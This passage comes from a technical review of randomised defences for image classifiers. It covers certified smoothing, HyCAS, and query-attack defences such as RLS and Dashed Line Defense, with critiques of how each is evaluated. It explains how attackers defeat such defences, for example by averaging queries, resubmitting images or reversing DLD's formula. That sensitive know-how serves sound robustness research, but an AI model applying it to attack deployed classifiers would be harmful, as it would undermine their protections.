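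For free attacks on two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove nearly the opposite, that some fixed classifier is always at least as robust as a given random one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat" instead of "dog". For any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define a fixed classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers "cat" whenever $h(x)$ exceeds $\alpha$. Then

$$R(h) \;\ge\; \int_0^1 R(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha \;\ge\; \inf_\alpha R(h^\alpha)$$

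The random classifier's error is at least the average error of the threshold classifiers, and the best threshold classifier's error is no higher than that average.

For the coin toss between A and B, the fixed classifier has two useful thresholds. With the low one, it answers "cat" if either network does, and with the high one, only if both do. Suppose the attacker can fool either network on every image, but never both at once. Under the low threshold, the classifier gets every cat right, because one network always still answers "cat", but it gets every dog wrong, because fooling one network is enough. If half the images are cats, it scores 50%, the same as the coin toss. If 70% are cats, it scores 70%, while the coin toss still scores 50%.

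The fixed rule requires running both networks on every image, while the coin toss requires running only one. For a defender with limited computing power, this may be the best reason to randomise.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also show that randomizing over a family of two-label classifiers can't help if the family contains the "either" and "both" combinations of any of its members. The best fixed member is then as robust as the best random mixture. The set of all possible classifiers meets this condition, but networks of one fixed size generally don't, because combining two of them takes a bigger network.

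Neither result settles the question for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For example, five images could form a ring in which neighbours have different labels and the changes allowed to each image overlap only with those allowed to its two neighbours. A fixed classifier can give only one answer in each overlap, so it can't protect two neighbours, and at most two of the five images (40%) are safe. A random classifier that chooses evenly between the two neighbours' labels in each overlap can classify every image correctly at least 50% of the time, whichever allowed change is made. With only two labels, the labels would have to alternate around the ring, so the number of images would be even, and a fixed classifier could also reach 50% by protecting every other image.

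Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study this kind of arrangement. For data made up of separate points, they identify three structural conditions the data must meet for randomness to help, and construct examples in which it significantly lowers the best achievable error. These examples don't show whether photographs meet the conditions at the usual perturbation limit.

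*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that choosing a network at random is never less robust than using the worst network in the set. The common practice of averaging the networks' scores lacks this guarantee, and the paper gives an example in which averaging is less robust than every individual network. This can happen when networks are overconfident. If network A is right by a small margin on one image and wrong by a large margin on another, and network B is the reverse, each is right on one of the two images, but their average is wrong on both.

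### Why robustness is hard to measure

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained one adversarially, then trained the other on adversarial images built against the first, and used the second network 20% of the time. Under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. On clean images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network. The attack followed the exact gradient of the average loss over both networks, so sampling noise couldn't have weakened it.

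*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the problem was following the average. For example, suppose an image is a point near the boundaries of two linear classifiers, one 0.9 to the right and the other 0.9 straight up. An attacker who can move the point by up to 1 can fool either classifier by moving right or up, but can't fool both at once, because crossing both boundaries takes a move of 1.27. True robust accuracy is therefore 50%.

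The averaged gradient points diagonally. A diagonal move of 1 covers only 0.71 in each direction, so it crosses neither boundary and measured accuracy is 100%. More steps don't help the attack, because with the usual logistic loss, the average loss is higher at the end of the diagonal (0.60) than after moving straight right (0.54), even though moving right fools one of the classifiers.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for binary linear classifiers, every step of the averaged attack matches a step of ordinary PGD against a substitute classifier that may not be in the mixture. The averaged attack can therefore miss a change to the input that would succeed. Their attack, ARC, goes through the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, it looks for a step that would fool that network and keeps the step only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

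The ARC attack provably finds a successful change to the input whenever one exists against mixtures of linear classifiers. Under a version of ARC for deep networks, mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method were less robust on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained network, across five architectures. The gain reported earlier for these mixtures came from testing them with a weaker attack.

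They add that training networks to have dissimilar gradients can artificially raise scores under the averaged attack. *DRIFT* trains its input filters this way, so attacking each of its four filters in turn would test it better than averaging over draws.

Standard test suites can fail even more badly. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser very gently for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely altered the images but masked the gradients. They then tested a random choice among three such pairs of denoiser and classifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 images under attacks limited to 8/255, for classifiers trained with a limit of 2/255.

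| Attack | One network | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Images built on the classifier without its denoiser | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The gradient-free Square Attack exposed much of the single network's weakness but had almost no effect when the network was chosen at random, so it could no longer reveal the masked gradients. The random choice itself added at most a few percentage points, since 18.2% and 15.2% are within each other's margins of error.

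Boytsov and colleagues found other signs of masking. As they raised the perturbation limit, accuracy fell much more slowly than for ordinary adversarially trained networks, and it stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely.

AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects a random classifier, but Boytsov and colleagues call it easy to miss. The version recommended for such classifiers averages gradients over 20 draws and leaves out Square Attack, so they added that attack themselves. AutoAttack worked well against their classifier that chose at random among three architectures without denoisers. Its reliability depends on whether the individual networks mask their gradients, which a tester may not know.

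According to Boytsov and colleagues, the RobustBench leaderboard did not accept randomised models as of 2024. This keeps such inflated scores off the leaderboard, but it also means that designers of random defences usually run AutoAttack themselves and choose its settings.

### Guarantees from random noise

One random method does come with a proof that covers every possible attack within a limit. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than

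$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is $0.125 \times 2.56 = 0.32$.

That is a small change. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it shifts each one by about 1.5 intensity levels out of 255. Shifting every value by the usual 8 levels would give a length of 1.74.

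The vote shares are also only estimates. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote establishes only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 0.95 when $\sigma$ is 0.25. More noise raises this limit but makes images harder to recognise. In tests by Dhar and colleagues, doubling $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the clean accuracy of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier from 75.3% to 65.2%.

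The theorem holds for any network because the noise is added to the image. Noisy copies of an image and of a slightly changed version of it have largely overlapping distributions, so the network must give similar vote shares for both.

A random channel mask doesn't have this effect. For example, a network with a single input pixel might classify the image as "cat" when the brightness is below 0.5 and "dog" above, whatever the mask. Changing the brightness from 0.499 to 0.501 would then switch the vote from unanimously "cat" to unanimously "dog". With Gaussian noise on the pixel instead, the vote at 0.499 would be almost evenly split, and the formula would give a radius of 0.001, the exact distance to the boundary. To get a radius from random masks, a designer also needs to know how fast the network's output can change with its input.

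### What HyCAS proves

HyCAS, which combines random filters with random masks, is meant to supply that missing bound. Dhar and colleagues rescale its filters so that no convolution's output can change by more than its input does. Each of the three parallel streams then adds a masked copy of its output to the original. Because the mask values lie between 0 and 1, this multiplies every activation by a factor between 1 and 2, so the stream's output can change by at most twice as much as its input.

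If the whole network obeys the same limit, a change of length $r$ moves each class score by at most $2r$. The top score can fall by $2r$ while the runner-up rises by $2r$, so the answer can't change until $4r$ reaches the gap between them:

$$r = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up}}{4}$$

A gap of 2 guarantees a radius of 0.5. Without the masks, the limit would be 1 instead of 2, and the same gap would guarantee a radius of 1. The masks therefore weaken the guarantee unless training with them widens the gaps enough to compensate.

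The proof covers one block, and Dhar and colleagues state that any stack of blocks obeys the same limit. That doesn't follow, because the limits multiply. Ten blocks with a limit of 2 each have a combined limit of 1,024. Their training procedure multiplies the final layer by 2 divided by the combined limit, here 1/512, which restores the limit of 2 but shrinks every score gap by the same factor. HyCAS replaces every convolutional layer, and its CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-110, has more than a hundred of them. Dhar and colleagues mention scaling the network's shortcut connections as well, but they don't prove a limit for the result. The proof also doesn't account for how HyCAS's masks depend on the image.

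They also run randomised smoothing on the same network, and their algorithm returns the answer with the larger radius. Each radius is valid only for its own classifier. Suppose the score gap gives "cat" with a radius of 0.5 and smoothing gives "dog" with a radius of 0.3. A change of length 0.2 could shift the radii to 0.3 and 0.5, and the system would then answer "dog", even though it had guaranteed "cat" for any change of length up to 0.5.

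### What HyCAS measures

Dhar and colleagues count an image as certified at a given radius if the system classifies it correctly and the computed radius is at least that large. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Adaptive randomised smoothing was the strongest earlier method they tested.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
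| Randomised smoothing | 75.3% | 60.2% | 43.4% | 26.1% |
| Adaptive randomised smoothing | 84.1% | 67.3% | 51.4% | 39.1% |
| HyCAS | 85.4% | 70.1% | 56.7% | 44.3% |

With the same noise, HyCAS still certifies 8.5% of images at a radius of 2. Smoothing alone can't certify a radius above 0.95 with this noise and 100,000 samples, so these certificates must come from the score gap, and they are valid only if the bound on the whole network is correct.

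The random masks contribute little to certified accuracy. At a radius of 0.75 and $\sigma = 0.5$, Dhar and colleagues raised it from 32.4% with plain smoothing to 44.3% by adding one component at a time. The masks, added last, accounted for 2.0 of the 11.9 points. Most of the gain came from the bounded convolutions, the random filters and a component that removes fine detail from the features.

The ImageNet comparison is less trustworthy. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the paper reports 48.7% for plain smoothing at a radius of 0.25 and exactly 0% at 0.5. A radius of 0.5 needs only a 97.7% vote share, which 43.4% of CIFAR-10 images reached. It is hard to believe that no ImageNet photograph did, so the baseline figures probably contain an error.

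The evidence that HyCAS resists attacks on individual pixel values comes mostly from measurement rather than proof. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it certifies 23.4% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at a radius of 2. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual limit, produces a change of length 1.74, so if the certificates hold, they cover between 12.5% and 23.4% of images at that limit. Measured accuracy under 20-step PGD at the same limit was 70.1%. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because guarantees cover the worst case and this guarantee uses a different measure of distance. The rest could come from the weakness of the attack, which never averaged over the random draws.

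The two figures also describe different classifiers. The guarantees apply to a vote or an average over up to 100,000 random draws, which is in effect a fixed classifier. In the attack tests, HyCAS classified each image using one set of random values. At the reported 5.14 milliseconds per pass, the 100,000 passes for the certified version would take nearly nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 33 seconds for the same number of passes through an ordinary ResNet-110.

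## Random features against attackers who only see outputs

Most of the tests so far assume an attacker who has the network's weights. A query attacker sees only the outputs but can query the network many times. Randomness hinders this attacker by obscuring the small differences in scores that guide the search for an adversarial image. But it also helps the attacker, because an image that the network classifies correctly on one try may fool it on the next.

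### How a query attack works

Many services return a score for each class as well as the answer. A query attacker who sees the scores tracks the margin, the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$f(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} s_j(x)$$

The network is wrong once the margin drops below zero. The simplest attack makes a small random change $u$ to the image, queries the network again and computes

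$$h = f(x+u) - f(x)$$

If $h$ is negative, the attacker keeps the change. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another. Square Attack works this way, changing a square patch at a random position each time. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) report that on ImageNet it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its type. Other attacks combine many values of $h$ to estimate the gradient. Label-only attacks don't use scores, and instead search for the direction in which the predicted label changes soonest.

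A single small change usually moves the margin very little, so a little noise can hide its effect. Suppose a change lowers the margin from 0.500 to 0.499, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each reading. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the attacker misjudges the direction of the change 47% of the time. If the change had lowered the margin by 0.02, the attacker would misjudge it only 8% of the time.

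The attacker can send each image several times and average the scores, which is expectation over transformation without the gradients. Averaging 100 scores per image cuts the error rate for the smaller change from 47% to 24%. Averaging 400 cuts it to 8%, but each new image then takes 400 queries instead of one.

### Noise in the input, the output or the features

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input image. Later work calls this iRND, with "i" for input. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports that noise too weak to stop a white-box attack works surprisingly well against query attacks, which fits the example above.

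Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of the noise reversing the sign of $h$ is at most proportional to the noise divided by the size of $h$. This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the defence misleads the attacker often. In their tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of images when it queried each image once, but on only 12.1% when it averaged ten readings, with the same limit of 10,000 queries. Averaging helped NES, an attack that estimates gradients, much less, because repeating queries left it fewer steps. Its failure rate fell from 48.4% to 44.3%.

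The noise helped more when the network was already robust. An adversarially trained network withstood Square Attack on 49.9% of images without noise and 73.0% with it, even though the attacker could tune the number of repeats. The noise lowered the network's clean accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%.

A defender can also add noise to the output. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) does this only when the network's top confidence is below a threshold, because much of an attack takes place near class boundaries. The method, which later work calls oRND, cut the success of most targeted attacks on ImageNet to almost zero with a threshold of 0.3, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1%. But the top two classes at a boundary can each have a confidence of nearly 0.5, so an attacker who accepts any wrong answer can cross such a boundary without triggering the noise.

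The third method, randomized feature defense (RFD), adds noise inside the network. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, choose some layers and add an independent Gaussian number to every activation in them on each run. Their analysis treats the network as linear near the image. Under that approximation, the chance that the attacker misjudges a random change works out as

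$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\mu}}\;\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\!h} f\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\!x} f\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the variance of the defender's noise, $\mu$ is the variance of the attacker's change, and the two gradients measure how strongly the margin responds to the noisy features and to the pixels. If the noise and the change move the margin equally on average, the attacker is wrong 25% of the time. If the noise moves it ten times as much, the attacker is wrong 47% of the time. This rate can never exceed 50%, so the noise can hide the right direction but can't systematically mislead the attacker.

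RFD changes the contents of channels without rescaling them, so it isn't a gate. But the analysis depends only on how far each random draw moves the margin, so a random channel mask should hinder query attackers in much the same way. Sitatapatra's guard wouldn't, because its gates are always the same for the same image, so an attacker can compare outputs exactly.

Nguyen and colleagues found that noise in deeper layers usually gave more protection than input noise for the same loss of clean accuracy. They compared the two on VGG19 networks with about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. After 10,000 queries of Square Attack without averaging, the network with input noise had 27.1% accuracy and the one with feature noise had 58.4%. When the attacker used the same 10,000 queries but averaged the outputs of ten queries at a time, accuracy fell to 3.2% and 23.1%.

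### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) introduces another output defence, RLS, which multiplies all of a network's logits for a query by one random positive number $m$. Logits are the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities. The scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, but the gaps between the probabilities vary widely. If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the gap is 20 points. An $m$ of 0.5 shrinks it to 10 points, and an $m$ of 10 widens it to 97.

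The experiment used Square Attack against a ResNet-18 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes limited to 0.05 and up to 1,000 steps. At each step the attacker averaged 1, 5 or 10 readings of the model's output, so 10 readings per step allowed up to 10,000 queries. The table shows the attack's success rate. The results for 100 readings come from a separate test on 1,000 images.

| Defence | 1 reading | 5 readings | 10 readings | 100 readings |
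|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRND, noise 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| iRND, noise 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
| oRND | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 84.4% |
| RFD | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 83.9% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| RLS, $m$ from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

The wider version of RLS beats the other methods by at least 27 points when the attacker averages ten readings, but by about 10 points with 100 readings. The designers of RLS ran these tests and also chose RFD's noise level, since Nguyen and colleagues had published only the accuracy losses. Without averaging, Square Attack succeeded against the wider version on 43.1% of a 1,000-image sample but on 53.0% of all 10,000 test images. That difference is too large to be sampling error, and the paper doesn't explain it.

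Averaging probably isn't the best attack on RLS. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, and the random factor cancels out of a ratio of their differences:

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

If the three highest logits are 5, 4 and 1, the ratio is 0.25 whatever $m$ is. The ratio falls to zero as the second-highest logit approaches the highest, so an attacker could minimise it with one query per image. An attacker who sees only probabilities can compute the same ratio from their logarithms, unless a large $m$ makes the smaller probabilities round to zero. All the adaptive tests of RLS use averaging, so they don't measure how well it would resist this attack.

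RLS doesn't hinder label-only attacks, since it never changes the label. Dashtbani and colleagues regard these attacks as a smaller threat because they usually need many more queries. But Nguyen and colleagues found that RayS, a label-only attack, did more damage in their tests than the score-based attacks. RLS also makes the reported confidence less reliable, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

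### An attacker who keeps trying

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who needs only one success and can submit the same image repeatedly. The attacker doesn't need scores or any further optimisation. If the defence stops each try with probability 0.9, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

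$$1 - 0.9^N$$

An attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten tries and a 90% chance within 22. Against a fixed network with 90% accuracy on such images, resubmitting a failed image achieves nothing. The coin toss between two networks gave 50% robust accuracy against a single attempt but would give 3% against five.

These figures assume that every image has the same chance of getting through. If a random defence always stops nine images in ten and never stops the tenth, it also stops 90% on average, but resubmitting an image doesn't help. How much a persistent attacker gains therefore depends on how often the answer to the same image varies.

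Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect randomised smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, without adversarial changes, and grouped the predictions into votes. They compared the results with a deterministic version that always used the same noise. As the number of tries grew, the random version's chance of being right every time fell below the deterministic version's accuracy, even with 100 copies per vote.

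To test whether randomness was necessary against white-box attacks, they then fixed the random noise in three defences and attacked both versions of each. Smoothing was about equally robust with fixed and random noise once it used five or more copies. A defence that cleans up images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, had nearly identical robustness with and without randomness. DiffPure, which cleans up images by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it matched the random version.

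Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from denoising. The 21-point drop is still large, though the attack's weakness against changing noise may explain part of it. A fixed pattern lets the attacker compute exact gradients, so 67% may be closer to the network's real robustness.

The evaluation tool Subspace Grid-sweep requires a deterministic defence. It picks one to six perpendicular directions in the space of possible images, lays a grid over them and tests every grid point within the perturbation limit. Six directions with nine divisions each give at most 531,441 points. The tool then runs PGD restricted to the same directions. If the grid finds adversarial images that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

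They tried it on k-winners-take-all, the defence that relies on jumps in the network's output. Of the images on which at least one method fooled the network, the grid succeeded on 95% and a single run of PGD on 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. With 20 runs, PGD succeeded on 91% for the defended network and 100% for the undefended one. The tool can expose masked gradients, but it can't establish robustness, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions and the grid covers at most six.

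Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness hinders query attacks, but see this as a problem for evaluators, who use those attacks to check for masked gradients. Their case against randomness is therefore stronger for white-box defences than for an online service that hides its weights and aims to slow attackers.

### Why one defence dropped its random version

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) present a method (DLD) meant to mislead attackers who compare scores, without changing the predicted label. DLD divides the possible margins into intervals and replaces each true margin with a value from one of two branches. On the upper branch the reported margin rises with the true one, and on the lower branch it falls. With the default settings, an image with a true margin of 2 gets a reported margin of 3.2 or 1.2, and an image with a true margin of 1.5 gets 2.85 or 1.35. An attacker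 who sees 1.2 for the first image will reject the second, even though its true margin is lower, because both of its possible reported margins are higher than 1.2.

In the deterministic version, narrow bands within each interval determine the branch. The random version picks a branch at random for each query, and Fu and colleagues use it only to prove theorems. An attacker can send the random version the same image repeatedly until it returns two different margins. The larger margin comes from the upper branch, which rises with the true margin, so the attacker can tell which of two images is better by comparing their larger margins. In the example, the attacker compares 3.2 with 2.85 and correctly keeps the second image.

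Fu and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs $1 + 1/(p(1-p))$ queries on average to see both outcomes, where $p$ is the chance of the upper branch. This gives 5 for a fair coin, but the correct number is 3, because the attacker sees one outcome on the first query and needs two more on average to see the other. The correct general formula is $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$. An unfair coin with $p = 0.9$ raises the number to about 10, which is still practical for an attacker.

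Their experiments couldn't have revealed this leak, because none of their four versions of Square Attack repeats a query for this purpose. On WideResNet-50, the random and deterministic versions of the defense correctly classified 61.3% and 60.9% of 1,000 ImageNet images under the most damaging version of the attack. The undefended network correctly classified 1.6% under the standard attack.

An attacker who knows the deterministic version's settings can work out the true margin from a single reading, because within each interval the upper branch's values all lie above the lower branch's. With the default settings, a reported margin between 0 and 1.8 comes from the lower branch, and one between 1.8 and 6 from the upper. For example, a reported margin of 1.2 must come from a true margin of $(1.8 - 1.2)/0.3 = 2$. Keeping the settings secret would help only until an attacker worked them out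 from the outputs. Fu and colleagues don't test this attack, so their results show only that DLD resists attackers who don't reverse its formula.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), including one of the designers of RLS, make a similar criticism of randomness. They argue that attackers can cancel out random defences by averaging. They propose a deterministic rule that alters the scores so that the attacker's estimated gradient points away from the true one. The rule needs the network's gradients to compute each answer.

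A deterministic rule can be predictable. An earlier defence reshaped the margin into a wave, and Dashtbani and colleagues beat it by switching between lowering and raising the margin whenever progress stalled. This raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

### Limits, fixed draws and detection

A service can limit the number of queries, which works best against an attacker who needs to average. If comparing two images takes 400 readings of each, a limit of 1,000 queries allows only one comparison. Limits help less when the attacker doesn't average, because many attacks succeed early. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, cutting the limit from 10,000 queries to 1,000 lowered Square Attack's success only from 86.4% to 76.1% against iRND (with noise of 0.01), from 69.0% to 61.7% against RFD and from 56.4% to 51.3% against the narrower version of RLS. A limit tight enough to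 stop 22 submissions of one image would also block many ordinary customers. Limits also have no effect on an attacker who owns the device, and an online attacker can open several accounts.

Another option is to fix the random draw for each image, for example by generating it from the image and a secret key. *ADS-C* (2026), which concerns people who copy a model by training on its outputs, uses a fixed draw per input so that repeated queries return nothing new. However, if an input gets a bad draw, the model gets it wrong every time. A fixed draw stops an attacker who resubmits an identical image, but not one who alters it slightly. Changing one value of a CIFAR-10 image by one intensity level barely affects the true margin but gives the attacker a fresh draw, and each image has up to 6,144 such near-copies to average over.

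Using the same draw for every image, as Lucas and colleagues do, removes that loophole. But the noise is then the same for both queries in each comparison, so a query attacker is attacking an ordinary deterministic network. The defender can't remove all the variation that a persistent attacker exploits and still keep the noise that disrupts these comparisons.

The service can instead look for suspicious sequences of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and checking it for signs that someone is building an adversarial image. A detector that matches similar images, not just identical ones, would also catch the near-copies that defeat fixed draws. But Qin and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over a long period, which forces the service to store and search a long history. *Theoretically Principled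 Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch and shows that catching more of them means more false alarms.

False alarms are a particular problem for the security cameras that Sitatapatra was meant to protect. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that similarity-based detectors may flag a series of harmless stills from a surveillance camera. A camera that sends one frame a second produces 86,400 a day, most of them nearly identical, so its normal traffic looks much like an attack. The paper also notes that some label-only attacks get past Blacklight, a detector that compares hashes of small pieces of each image.
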